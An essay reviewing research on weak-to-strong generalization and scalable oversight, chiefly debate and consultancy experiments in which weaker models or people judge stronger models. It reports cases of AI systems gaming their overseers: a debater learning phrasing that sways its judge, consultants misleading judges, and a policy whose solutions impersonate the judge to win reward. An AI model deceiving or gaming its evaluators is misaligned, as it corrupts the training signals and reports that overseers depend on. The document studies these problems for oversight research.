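Leike and Radhakrishnan both write as if weak-to-strong generalization were a method that researchers can combine with others. In 2025 someone on an online forum for alignment researchers asked whether it is a technique at all. OpenAI's researchers had presented their setup as an analogy for people supervising superhuman models. Many definitions of scalable oversight describe the same task. One defines it as ensuring safe behavior with limited access to the true objective, and another as supervision that remains reliable after models reach human level. On these definitions, scalable oversight is a problem, and the weak-to-strong experiment is a small-scale model of that problem that researchers can use to develop solutions.

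The questioner found it hard to say what the weak-to-strong part of a combination is. Sometimes it seemed to be only the hope that a powerful model will generalize well from imperfect labels. The questioner also asked why, if the strong model isn't deceptive, anyone would use labels from a weak model when the strong one could produce them.

The one person who replied placed weak-to-strong generalization within scalable oversight, using the term for both a phenomenon and the research area that studies it. Researchers in this area ask how a stronger student learns what a weaker teacher is trying to demonstrate. A technique would have to specify how people give the demonstrations and how the student uses them. The respondent thought people should ultimately be the weak teachers. A trusted small model might produce some useful training data, but developers shouldn't depend on that alone.

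This answers the question about labels. The small model in the experiments stands in for a person, to show what happens when the supervisor knows less than the student. The complaint that there is no technique is less convincing, because the confidence loss and bootstrapping are specific training methods. When Leike writes of applying the "best" weak-to-strong technique, the phrase can refer to whichever method turns out to work.

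OpenAI's wording contributed to the confusion. Burns and colleagues define weak-to-strong generalization as a phenomenon, then write of "weak-to-strong techniques" in Appendix G. OpenAI's announcement calls the work both a new research direction and a simple analogy. "Scalable oversight" also has two meanings. In the lecture slides *Scalable Reward Learning*, Peter Hase of Stanford University uses it first for the original problem and then for one of two frameworks for solving that problem. The framework he calls scalable oversight improves people's ability to evaluate, and the other is weak-to-strong generalization, which he sums up as "just generalize correctly".

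### Inside or beside scalable oversight

Later papers differ in the same way, and some keep weak-to-strong generalization and scalable oversight apart. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024) treats scalable oversight as a separate aid, in which the strong model helps its weak teachers produce better labels. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* discusses the two topics in separate paragraphs. This separation fits the narrower definition in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), where scalable oversight means training protocols that let people give accurate training signals, since weak-to-strong training starts from inaccurate ones.

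Other papers treat weak-to-strong generalization as part of scalable oversight. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) lists it first among protocols, ahead of debate and training on AI feedback. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) includes it among studies of weak evaluators that judge or train stronger models directly. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) places it next to amplification as a source of training signals.

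Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) reverse the relation in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, treating weak-to-strong generalization as the wider subject and scalable oversight as an approach to it in which the weak party rewards the strong one.

No experiment can settle which usage is right, but the choice affects what researchers measure. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues score an oversight protocol by how far it rewards an AI agent for telling the truth:

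$$\mathrm{ASD}=\log p_{\text{true}}-\log p_{\text{false}}.$$

In the agent score difference (ASD), $p_{\text{true}}$ is the probability that the judge assigns to the correct answer after an agent has argued for it, and $p_{\text{false}}$ is the probability that the judge assigns to the wrong answer after an agent has argued for that one. If $p_{\text{true}}$ is 0.8 and $p_{\text{false}}$ is 0.6, the score is about 0.29.

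One of their baselines is a judge who answers without hearing from the agent, a setup they liken to ordinary supervised learning. The weak supervisor in OpenAI's 2023 work also answers without hearing from the student. Its ASD would therefore depend only on its own answers and would be the same whether the student copied its errors or overcame them. PGR measures the student's performance instead.Scoring weak-to-strong training by ASD, as if it were another oversight protocol, would miss the effect that OpenAI reported.

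The definition of scalable oversight also affects claims about its use and about the influence of weak-to-strong generalization. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a frontier laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production. Whether that is true depends on which methods count as scalable oversight. If training on AI feedback counts, then laboratories that train their models that way are counterexamples. Similarly, if weak-to-strong generalization is part of scalable oversight, every paper about it is by definition a change in oversight research. Otherwise, its influence has to show in work on debate, amplification and the other methods.

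Developers who expect any single safety method to fail sometimes may use several, but this helps only if the methods fail under different conditions. Dung and Mai illustrate this with ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. The probability that all ten fail at once is one in ten billion if their failures are independent, but 10% if they always fail together.

Dung and Mai discuss weak-to-strong generalization under the heading of scalable oversight, with debate and amplification. But when they compare seven alignment methods by the conditions in which each might fail, weak-to-strong generalization most resembles RLHF and training on AI feedback. All three are cheap to adopt. RLHF may fail once models far surpass their human raters, and the other two may fail if capabilities jump suddenly. All three are also vulnerable to models that become deceptive early in training and to dangerous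 generalization from the training itself. Debate could expose a deceptive model, because an opponent has a reason to point out the deception. A developer who added weak-to-strong training to RLHF and counted it as a layer of scalable oversight would therefore overestimate the added protection.

Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and some of their entries are open to question. Their table lists amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but their text says it may be prone to both. They also treat it as a weakness of weak-to-strong training if evaluating a task is no easier than performing it, whereas Leike suggests using the method on exactly such tasks. The disagreement depends on where the labels come from. If people have to label the hard tasks themselves, the labels will be poor, as Dung and Mai expect. Leike's proposal can avoid this if people label other tasks that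 they can judge and the model generalizes to the hard ones, but nobody can check that generalization.

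## Debates judged by weaker models, 2023 to 2024

Leike's proposal for combining debate with weak-to-strong training begins with people reading debates and deciding which side is right. Training a model on those verdicts makes sense only if debate makes the judges clearly more accurate than they would be alone. Researchers measured this effect in four studies in 2023 and 2024. Two came out in November 2023, a month before OpenAI's weak-to-strong paper, so its results can't have influenced them.

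### Human debaters, then a trained judge

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* tested debate with human debaters and human judges. The researchers, mostly at New York University (NYU), recruited 19 people, including 12 members of the university's debate team, to debate and judge questions about science-fiction stories. The questions came from QuALITY, a reading comprehension dataset, and most readers given only 45 seconds with the story had answered them wrongly. Two debaters read the whole story and each defended one of two answers. The only parts of the story the judge saw were short quotations that the debaters chose to reveal. After every round, the judge gave a probability for each answer, then either asked for another round or ended the debate.

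For comparison, the researchers devised consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert who argues for the wrong answer half of the time. They intended it as a worst case of RLHF, where a lone rater faces a model that knows more and may be misleading. Judges chose correctly in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, a significant difference (p = 0.04). Consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the consultancies that ended in a mistake, the judge never got the consultant to reveal the decisive evidence, which an opponent in a debate would have an incentive to quote.

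These accuracies flatter the judges somewhat. The researchers also scored each judge by

$$S=\log_2 p-0.05\,t,$$

where $p$ is the judge's final probability for the correct answer and $t$ is the number of times the judge asked to continue. Someone who declares 50% at the outset and stops scores −1. Debates averaged −0.89 and consultancies −1.24, so by this score the average consultancy was worse than no conversation at all. The penalty for length accounts for part of the loss, and overconfidence probably accounts for much of the rest. Even in debates, judges who were at least 95% sure were right only 88% of the time. Radhakrishnan's later idea of training a reward model only on confident choices would have let a fair number of these errors through.

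When GPT-4 took over the experts' role, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, so debate no longer had an advantage. GPT-4 was also poor at deceiving judges, who were right more often when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than when it argued for the right one (74%). The researchers conclude that more skilled experts make debate more accurate and consultancy less so. If that holds for future models, debate will improve along with the models it oversees. But the evidence is a single comparison between GPT-4 and a group of people, and the GPT-4 results didn't differ significantly from either of the human results.

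The researchers call their design a variant of sandwiching, with skilled humans standing in for a powerful AI. A month later, Burns and colleagues did the opposite, using a small model in place of a human.

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, by Ansh Radhakrishnan, describes an experiment on QuALITY with models in every role. The judge and debaters all started as finetuned versions of Claude 2, so the debaters' only advantage was that they could read the passage. Each debater wrote a single argument without seeing the other's. The debaters were trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward equal to the judge's raw score for the debater's own answer minus its score for the other answer, and the judge was trained at the same time on the correct answers. Over 50 training steps, the judge's accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, while a "blind" judge that saw no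 arguments stayed at about 67%.

In earlier runs without judge training, the debater learned phrases that made the judge more likely to side with it. It would open its case for a wrong answer by granting that the right one might look correct at first glance. This is a form of reward overoptimization, and it occurred even though the judge had started from the same model as the debater. Training the judge in parallel removed the problem, but this requires known correct answers. Radhakrishnan therefore proposed a harder test, in which researchers freeze the trained judge, train debaters on a new kind of task, and check whether the judge's verdicts are still accurate.

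Radhakrishnan adds that Anthropic was already exploring tasks on which a less capable model judges a more capable one. So researchers there had thought of using small models to judge debates between larger ones before OpenAI published its results.

### Persuasive debaters and persuasive consultants

The NYU researchers suspected that GPT-4 argued too badly for debate to help. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found ways to make models argue better. They kept the stories hidden from the judge and had two debaters argue for three rounds, with a tool that marked whether each quotation came from the story. For each turn, a debater drafted up to 16 arguments, and another model, which also couldn't read the story, picked the most convincing. In the main results, OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo both argued and judged, so the judge was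 "weaker" only because it had less information. The debaters in these results owed their persuasiveness to the selection among drafts, although Quanta Magazine described them as trained to be persuasive.

The judges' accuracy depended heavily on the protocol:

| What the judge had to go on | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and two answers | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
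| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| The full story | 92.5% | about 89% |

The last human figure comes from the dataset's creators. Khan and colleagues expect people to score higher on the questions in their study, because they kept only those that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly.

A tournament tested the persuasiveness of 20 debaters, built from four models with different amounts of drafting and revision. Each debater received an Elo rating, as used in chess, based on how often the judge sided with it. Debaters were more persuasive when they defended the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher ratings. When a debater argued against a copy of itself, the judge was more accurate if the debater had a high rating.

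In consultancy, by contrast, more persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate. Choosing among drafts helped consultants most when arguing for the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues suspect that RLHF had already made the models good at defending the truth, which left more room for improvement in defending falsehoods.

The debate result is valuable because computing the rating requires only the judge's choices, not the correct answers. If the pattern holds, a developer could get more accurate verdicts on questions that nobody can check by training debaters to win arguments about them.

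The human judges, 21 people who gave 953 verdicts in the final test, did no better when they could question the debaters than when they only read a transcript. They were also more cautious than the NYU judges. When Khan and colleagues discarded verdicts on debate transcripts that were given with less than 75% confidence, they kept 65% of the questions, and 94% of the remaining verdicts were correct. This makes training on confident human verdicts look more promising, but GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident when it judged the same transcripts.

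Two further tests cast doubt on how much the arguing contributed. Compared with debates in which debaters could both quote the story and argue, GPT-4-Turbo judged more accurately when they could only quote and less accurately when they could only argue. The model judges also did best after one or two rounds, although the theory of Irving and colleagues depends on each side answering the other. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from the verified quotations. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without them a dishonest debater could invent a story in which its answer was right. Someone overseeing a superhuman model may not have a text to check its claims against.

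An appendix to the paper by Khan and colleagues describes tests closer to the weak-to-strong problem. Claude 2 judged debates between copies of the stronger GPT-4 on benchmarks such as MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, with no information hidden from the judge. It did no better than it had alone. When GPT-4 judged copies of itself, debate helped on only one of ten benchmarks. They thought the weaker judge's limited ability to weigh arguments was the obstacle, and recommended trying again with the next generation of models.

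### Judges with less ability

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, a paper from Google DeepMind, studied debates judged by weaker models. The debater was Gemini 1.5 Pro, then one of Google's strongest models. The judges were the small open model Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro, and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. The researchers used 128 questions from each of nine tasks. On three tasks, the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. On five others, covering subjects such as mathematics, logic and graduate-level science, the judge and debaters had the same information. The ninth task used questions with images that the judge and debaters could all see.

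Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on all three types of task, though the paper is inconsistent about whether the difference on the image task is statistically significant. The consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always trusts it is right only 50% of the time, however much it knows. Debate can beat consultancy just by protecting trusting judges from being misled in this way, which makes the result less impressive. The DeepMind researchers also call consultancy a weak baseline, and they compare debate with the judge's own unaided answers.

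On the tasks with a hidden text, debate helped every judge except Gemma 7B. All four did better still when they could read the text themselves. On the five tasks with no hidden text, GPT-3.5 gained from debate (p = 0.037), but the difference for Gemini 1.0 Pro wasn't significant (p = 0.1). Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse with debate.

The researchers give most weight to GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, since Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow the arguments and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters. They conclude that debate brings little or no benefit on these tasks. One p-value of 0.037 among several comparisons does little to change that conclusion. Verdicts from these debates would hardly have been better training labels than the judges' unaided answers, the kind of label Burns and colleagues used. Any further improvement would have had to come almost entirely from generalization.

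The judges may have been the weak point. The researchers examined 12 logic questions that Gemini 1.5 Pro, the strongest judge, judged wrongly after a debate. In 11, the judge had made a logical error, often after the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in the other side's case. The researchers suggest that ordinary finetuning prepares models to answer questions rather than judge debates, and that training them to judge might help. Asking judges to reason step by step before deciding made no difference or made them worse, perhaps because weak judges then relied on their own reasoning instead of the debaters'.

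The link that Khan and colleagues found between persuasiveness and accuracy was also weaker. More persuasive debaters led to somewhat more accurate verdicts on tasks with a hidden text, but the other tasks showed no clear trend. Choosing the best of four drafts seemed to raise Gemini 1.5 Pro's rating without significantly improving the judge's accuracy, and three rounds of debate were no better than one. Developers who trained debaters to win could expect smaller gains in accuracy on these tasks than the QuALITY results suggest.

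### Letting the model choose its side

Outside an experiment, nobody knows which answer is right, so nobody can assign a model to defend the right or the wrong one. In *Open consultancy*, Roger (2024) proposes letting the AI choose which answer to defend. Roger argues that this can work even with a model that may be scheming against its overseers, as long as developers train it to give the most convincing answers and justifications it can.

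The DeepMind researchers tested a version of this without the training. In their open consultancy, the consultant defends the answer it would have given if asked directly. They also introduced open debate, in which one debater, the protagonist, defends its preferred answer and an opponent defends the other. Both tests reused existing transcripts. For open consultancy, they kept only the sessions in which the consultant's assigned answer matched its own choice. For open debate, they labeled the debater already defending the model's preferred answer as the protagonist.

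Gemini 1.5 Pro preferred the correct answer on 88% of the questions with a hidden text, 84% of those where neither side had extra information, and 71% of those with images. This makes the judge's overall accuracy a misleading measure. Let $c$ be the share of questions on which the model chooses correctly, $a$ the judge's accuracy on those questions, and $b$ the judge's accuracy on the rest. Overall accuracy is then

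$$ca+(1-c)b.$$

With $c=0.84$, a judge who always agrees with the model is right 84% of the time but never catches a mistake. As an invented example, suppose $a$ is 0.95 and $b$ is 0.10 with open consultancy, while $a$ is 0.85 and $b$ is 0.50 with open debate. Overall accuracy is then about 81% for consultancy and 79% for debate, but the judge catches five times as many of the model's mistakes with debate.

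With open consultancy, judges tended to accept the consultant's answer whether it was right or wrong. With open debate, they were somewhat less accurate than with open consultancy when the protagonist had chosen the right answer, and much more accurate when it had chosen the wrong one. On tasks with a hidden text, judges were more accurate overall with open consultancy. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well with both, while weaker judges did worse with open debate.

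For training, the judge's ability to catch the strong model's mistakes may matter more than its overall accuracy. If the strong model persuades the judge to accept a mistake, the label matches the model's existing answer, and training on it would strengthen the mistake, as would the confidence loss. An unaided weak supervisor also makes mistakes, but a strong student may detect some of them.

In a comment on *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Roger objected that the experiment didn't address the main uncertainty about open consultancy, which is whether defending what it believes is the best strategy for a model trained to be as convincing as possible. Finding out probably requires finetuning. Roger had also suggested that people should trust the consultant's answers once it is trained. The judge would then matter only during training, and success would be measured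 by the consultant's own accuracy afterward. The weak-to-strong experiments measure the strong model's accuracy, whereas both 2024 debate papers measure the judge's. The DeepMind researchers accept that prompting models to play these roles provides little evidence about how training would change them.

### What the 2024 papers took from OpenAI's

The DeepMind researchers cite Burns and colleagues as context, in a passage that lists weak-to-strong generalization, recursive reward modeling, amplification and others as proposals that a sandwiching test could evaluate. Their use of weak models in place of human judges resembles OpenAI's design, but they credit it to Khan and colleagues and to Radhakrishnan's update. The update came out before OpenAI's paper, which supports this attribution.

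In their introduction, Khan and colleagues cite the OpenAI paper, alongside Cotra's sandwiching proposal and the study by Bowman and colleagues, as an example of using less capable models to align more capable ones. They say that such approaches assume it is easier to recognize or criticize a correct answer than to produce one. That assumption fits debate but not the weak-to-strong experiments, where the supervisor never sees the student's answers. Later they more accurately present weak-to-strong training, in which weaker models supervise stronger ones directly, as an alternative to debate.

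Their design also came from the earlier debate work. They credit the hidden-text setup to the NYU researchers and Radhakrishnan, who was a co-author of their paper, and their trials with human judges began on November 9, 2023. But they did borrow OpenAI's measure. In an appendix they report performance gap recovered, with credit to Burns and colleagues, and calculate it as

$$\mathrm{PGR}=\frac{\text{judge's accuracy with the protocol}-\text{unaided accuracy}}{\text{accuracy with the story}-\text{unaided accuracy}}.$$

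With the main figures for GPT-4-Turbo, this gives

$$\frac{75.6-48}{92.5-48}=\frac{27.6}{44.5}\approx 0.62$$

for debate, close to the 60% that they report. The same calculation gives about 13% for consultancy. Across judges, they found that debate recovered more of the gap when the judge was a more capable model, while consultancy recovered less. They cite the measure as one reason to use a judge at least as capable as GPT-4-Turbo, so it had some influence on their practical advice. The judges' accuracies and the debaters' ratings pointed the same way.

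This ratio measures how much of the benefit of reading the story a judge can get from a debate about it. Despite the name, it differs from OpenAI's ratio because all three accuracies are the judge's and there is no student.

The share of the gap recovered is also hard to calculate for human judges, because nobody knows exactly how accurately they would have answered with access to the story. Debate recovered 97% of the gap if they would have scored 89%, and 70% if they would have scored 100%.

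A hypothetical experiment makes the difference between the two measures clear. Suppose developers train a model that can read the stories on debate verdicts that are 75.6% accurate, and that the same model would reach 92.5% if it trained on correct answers. If it copies every verdict, its accuracy is 75.6%. The debate formula still gives 62%, but PGR in the original sense is zero, because the student is no better than the judge who supervised it. If it instead learns to overcome some of the judge's errors and reaches 85%, its original PGR is

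$$\frac{85-75.6}{92.5-75.6}\approx 0.56.$$

Debate and training together would recover 83% of the gap, measured from the judge's unaided accuracy of 48%. Debate would account for 62 of those percentage points and generalization for 21. This would be one way to make the comparison of methods that Burns and colleagues mentioned. Neither Khan and colleagues nor the DeepMind researchers trained a student on their judges' verdicts, so they could measure only debate's contribution.

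## Training on a weak judge's debate verdicts

Two groups went further than the 2024 debate papers by finetuning a strong student on labels that a weak model produced with the help of a debate. This directly extends OpenAI's 2023 design. In 2026 the work moved to reinforcement learning, with the judge's verdict as the reward.

### Debate as an aid to labeling

In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning*, Jitao Sang and colleagues at Beijing Jiaotong University converted the science exam questions in the SciQ dataset into yes-or-no questions, as OpenAI had done. Two copies of a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters argued for and against a proposed answer over up to three rounds, and a Qwen chat model with 1.8 billion parameters then judged whether the answer was right. The researchers finetuned another copy of the larger model on 5,000 of the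 resulting labels.

Debate made the labels worse. One question was what organic chemistry studies, and the proposed answer was hydrogen. The weak model rejected this answer when asked directly, explaining that the field studies organic compounds. But it accepted the answer after reading one argument that hydrogen is the most abundant element in living organisms and another that organic chemistry deals with compounds containing carbon.

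Sang and colleagues mainly blame the models. The debaters were base models that followed instructions poorly, and the judge was so small that it struggled with the longer text. This fits DeepMind's impression that Gemma 7B was too weak to follow a debate. Sang and colleagues also suggest that debate suits subjective questions better than factual ones. That explanation is less convincing, since debate has worked best on reading comprehension questions with definite answers.

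The labels improved with a simpler kind of help, in which the larger model wrote a short passage of background knowledge about each question and the weak model read it before labeling. The researchers also tried an ensemble, running this procedure 11 times and combining the verdicts. The passages differed between runs because the model samples its text at random.

| How the weak model labeled | Label accuracy | Student accuracy | Student's lead over its labels |
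|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 67.6% | 82.6% | 15.0 points |
| After one round of debate | 64.2% | 81.9% | 17.7 points |
| After three rounds of debate | 66.7% | 82.2% | 15.5 points |
| With background knowledge | 74.9% | 84.8% | 9.9 points |
| With background knowledge, 11 runs merged | 76.8% | 85.1% | 8.3 points |

The student's generalization matters far more than any change in the labels. Making the labels 9.2 points more accurate improved the student by only 2.5 points, and the drop after debate is small enough to be noise. The study has no strong ceiling, so it can't give a PGR or show how much more the student could have improved. The background passages helped only because the larger model wrote them in good faith. An overseer who couldn't trust that model would have no protection against a false passage, which is the problem debate was designed to solve.

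Better labels didn't always produce a better student. In a separate test with GPT-2 models, Sang and colleagues tried bagging, which meant training many copies of the smallest model on random resamples of the data and combining their predictions. Label accuracy rose from 66.1% to 68.9%, but the largest student stayed at 68.2%, below its supervisor. They also tried boosting, in which each new supervisor concentrates on items that earlier ones got wrong. One version raised label accuracy by a percentage point but left the largest student slightly worse. They suspect that boosting improved the labels on a few unusual items, which did little to help the student with the rest.

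### A judge trained to read debates

Lang, Huang and Li got better results in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) with larger models and a supervisor trained on debates. The supervisor was Qwen-7B and the student was Qwen-14B. They ruled out GPT-2 models as supervisors because these can't make use of a stronger model's help, the obstacle Radhakrishnan had described in 2023.

Two copies of Qwen-14B debated each item for three turns. Lang and colleagues added the transcript to the question and finetuned the supervisor on correct labels, so it could learn to weigh the arguments. They trained four supervisors this way, each on a different set of debates about the same questions, and averaged their predictions to make the student's labels. The tasks were SciQ, yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ), commonsense reading questions (CosmosQA), and human preferences between chatbot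 replies (AnthropicHH). The table gives accuracy, with PGR in parentheses.

| Task | Unaided supervisor | Student, ordinary weak labels | Student, confidence loss | Student, debate-aided labels | Strong ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 90.0% | 91.5% (44.1%) | 91.4% (41.2%) | 92.6% (76.5%) | 93.4% |
| BoolQ | 86.0% | 88.0% (51.3%) | 88.2% (56.4%) | 88.7% (69.2%) | 89.9% |
| CosmosQA | 87.5% | 88.2% (30.4%) | 87.9% (17.4%) | 88.8% (56.5%) | 89.8% |
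| AnthropicHH | 48.8% | 49.5% (35.0%) | 49.5% (35.0%) | 50.2% (70.0%) | 50.8% |

The PGR figures make the improvement look larger than it is. The supervisor and the ceiling are only two to four points apart, so a gain of about one point raises the ratio a lot. The AnthropicHH result is close to meaningless because even the model trained on correct labels scored 50.8%, and guessing would give about 50%.

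Lang and colleagues also don't report the accuracy of the debate-aided labels, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from better labels and how much from the student. Their PGR uses the unaided supervisor as its lower reference point, so on SciQ it would be 76.5% whether the averaged labels were 91% or 93% accurate. At 91%, the student, which scored 92.6%, would have improved on its labels by 1.6 points. At 93%, it would have done worse than its labels, and there would have been no weak-to-strong generalization.

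Much of the gain depended on having several debates. With a single debate-trained supervisor, the student did at most 0.2 points better than with ordinary weak labels. Using four supervisors that shared debates added at most 0.2 points. Giving each of the four its own debates raised the student 0.4 to 0.9 points above the single-supervisor result. The researchers didn't try four supervisors with varied texts of another kind, such as background passages, so it isn't clear that the benefit requires arguments on both sides.

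The paper compares debate with consultancy and with "market-making", in which one model argues against whichever answer the supervisor currently favors. Students trained with consultancy or market-making did about as well as students trained with ordinary labels. But the paper describes no ensembles for these two methods, and a single debate-trained supervisor beat them by at most 0.6 points.

Even so, this study comes closest to the comparison that OpenAI mentioned in its December 2023 paper but never ran. It measures an oversight method and a training method on the same scale, with the same unaided supervisor, student and ceiling. Debate outperformed the confidence loss on all four tasks, but the setup favored debate. In OpenAI's experiments the confidence loss needed a wide gap between supervisor and student, and here one model was only twice the size of the other.

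The 2023 paper clearly influenced Lang and colleagues, who started from OpenAI's code and default settings and used the paper's measure and baselines. Others sometimes connect the two lines of work only loosely. *Explanation, Debate, Align* (2024), for example, describes the confidence loss as an extension of debate, but nothing in that loss corresponds to an opponent or a judge.

### Verdicts as rewards

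Using verdicts as rewards in reinforcement learning depends on how well a weak judge can grade a stronger model's own answers. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested this on 976 programming problems and on 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the solver must infer a rule from example grids. They hid no information from the judges, which were less capable than the models they graded. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% of the puzzles alone, and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%.

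A proposer writes a solution and argues for it. A critic reads the solution and decides whether to agree with it, and the judge then rules on whether it is correct. The baseline is open consultancy, where the proposer argues for its own solution without a critic. This baseline avoids the unfair advantage that debate has over ordinary consultancy.

The researchers scored judges by macro-F1. For each of the two verdicts, "correct" and "incorrect", they computed

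$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN},$$

where $TP$ counts the solutions that rightly received that verdict, $FP$ those that wrongly received it, and $FN$ those that should have received it but didn't. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. It penalizes a judge that approves everything. If 60.8% of solutions are correct, such a judge has an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of only 0.378, because it never identifies an incorrect one.

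The researchers also reviewed transcripts in which the judge had ruled correctly, to see how often it had worked through the problem itself. The last two columns give these rates.

| Task | Debater / judge | Gain in macro-F1 from debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
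| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 points (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

The first figure depends on the judge's prompt. With simpler instructions, the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues treat as the more reliable estimate.

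Where debate helped, judges approved fewer wrong solutions and rejected about as many right ones as before. Elasky and colleagues consider wrongful approval the worse error in training, because rewarding a wrong answer reinforces the reasoning behind it, while failing to reward a right one only wastes a good example. Debate did better in this respect than in DeepMind's open debates of 2024, where judges caught more of the strong model's mistakes but were somewhat less accurate when it was right.

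They conclude that debate helps under two conditions. First, the critic must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than a judge who sees only the solution, since otherwise the judge has nothing to learn from it. In the two pairings where debate failed, the critic was slightly worse than the judge in the gpt-oss pairing and 0.7 points better in the smaller Qwen pairing. Second, the judge must treat the critic's objection as a claim to check. In both failed pairings, judges did much less checking of their own once they had a critic's opinion to summarize.

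Oversight schemes usually assume that evaluating is easier than producing, and every debater in the study was better at recognizing correct solutions than at finding them. This was just as true in the pairings that gained nothing, so it didn't predict the results.

Elasky and colleagues present the explanation as a hypothesis because they had only five pairings. Both conditions held in three pairings and both failed in two, so the data can't show whether either would suffice alone. The three successful pairings were also the most capable, which could instead explain their success.

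*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post that the same researchers rewrote in June 2026, gives a further reason to doubt the second condition. With the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall (the share of cases it identified correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Questions that mislead a critic are probably harder, which explains part of the drop. But the researchers suspect that the judges were largely "rubber stamping" the critic, even though the transcripts showed them working through the problem. If so, the reward is only as good as the critic, and a dishonest critic could control it.

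The post also adds mathematics problems, bringing the total to eight combinations of task and pairing, with gains over consultancy in five. One of the new gains arose only because consultancy made the judge less accurate. On mathematics, the gpt-oss judge scored 0.682 after consultancy and 0.746 after debate, but 0.750 when it saw only the solution. In the three pairings that gained in the original study, the judges did far better after debate than with the solution alone.

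A commenter on the post objected that macro-F1 favors judges who give both verdicts about equally often. The researchers replied that debate had improved ordinary accuracy by 7.6 to 10.9 points in those three pairings. The commenter also thought the protocol looked more like a grader with extra scaffolding than like adversarial debate, and the researchers accepted that it isn't adversarial. Their results support this description, since a single critique gave the whole benefit and rebuttals made no measurable difference. These experiments are therefore better evidence for critiques than for debate as Irving and colleagues conceived it.

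### What the 2023 result can support

Elasky and colleagues cite the 2023 experiments by Burns and colleagues as establishing that the approach underlying their judge setup is "viable in principle", but the experiments can't support so strong a claim. The supervisor in those experiments never graded the student's answers, so the results are weak evidence about whether a weak judge can grade a stronger model. Elasky and colleagues did measure this, so their own figures are better evidence.

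The 2023 result would matter if someone then trained a model on these imperfect verdicts and hoped it would overcome their errors. Even then, it would offer limited support, because students did worst on reward modeling, the OpenAI task closest to this setup, and OpenAI didn't test reinforcement learning. Elasky and colleagues didn't train a policy either, and they warn that better labels don't guarantee a better model. Their design comes from earlier debate and consultancy experiments and would have been the same had they not cited the 2023 result.

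### Training a model against a weak judge

In August 2026, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether debate training improves the model that answers the questions. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes the experiment, which used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). In RLAIF, a model supplies the reward in place of human raters. Earlier training work, such as *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), had tested whether trained debaters make the judge more accurate.

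The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which received no training. The tasks were competition-style mathematics problems, and the judge could solve about 67% of them itself. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

In the baseline, the solver writes a solution and the judge decides whether the final answer is right. The debate version adds a critic, which sees the solution and writes a critique before the judge decides. The judge votes eight times. The solver's reward $r$ is the share of votes in its favor, and the critic's reward is $1-r$. One model plays both roles and learns from both. Kenton and colleagues trained on the correct answers in one comparison run, which served as an approximate ceiling, and otherwise used them only to measure the results.

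Without a critic, the policy learned to fool the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. When training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or a critic, and by 60% nearly all did. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed about as reliable as before, and the policy's accuracy leveled off near its peak.

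Peak accuracy was 72.6% for the baseline, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% for training on correct answers. Kenton and colleagues report this as a performance gap recovered of 45%:

$$\frac{74.74-72.63}{77.30-72.63}=\frac{2.11}{4.67}\approx 0.45.$$

The lower reference point is a policy trained with the unaided judge, so this ratio isolates what debate adds. Starting instead from the judge's own 66.7% on the validation problems gives figures closer to OpenAI's:

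$$\frac{72.63-66.70}{77.30-66.70}\approx 0.56\ \text{(baseline)},\qquad \frac{74.74-66.70}{77.30-66.70}\approx 0.76\ \text{(debate)}.$$

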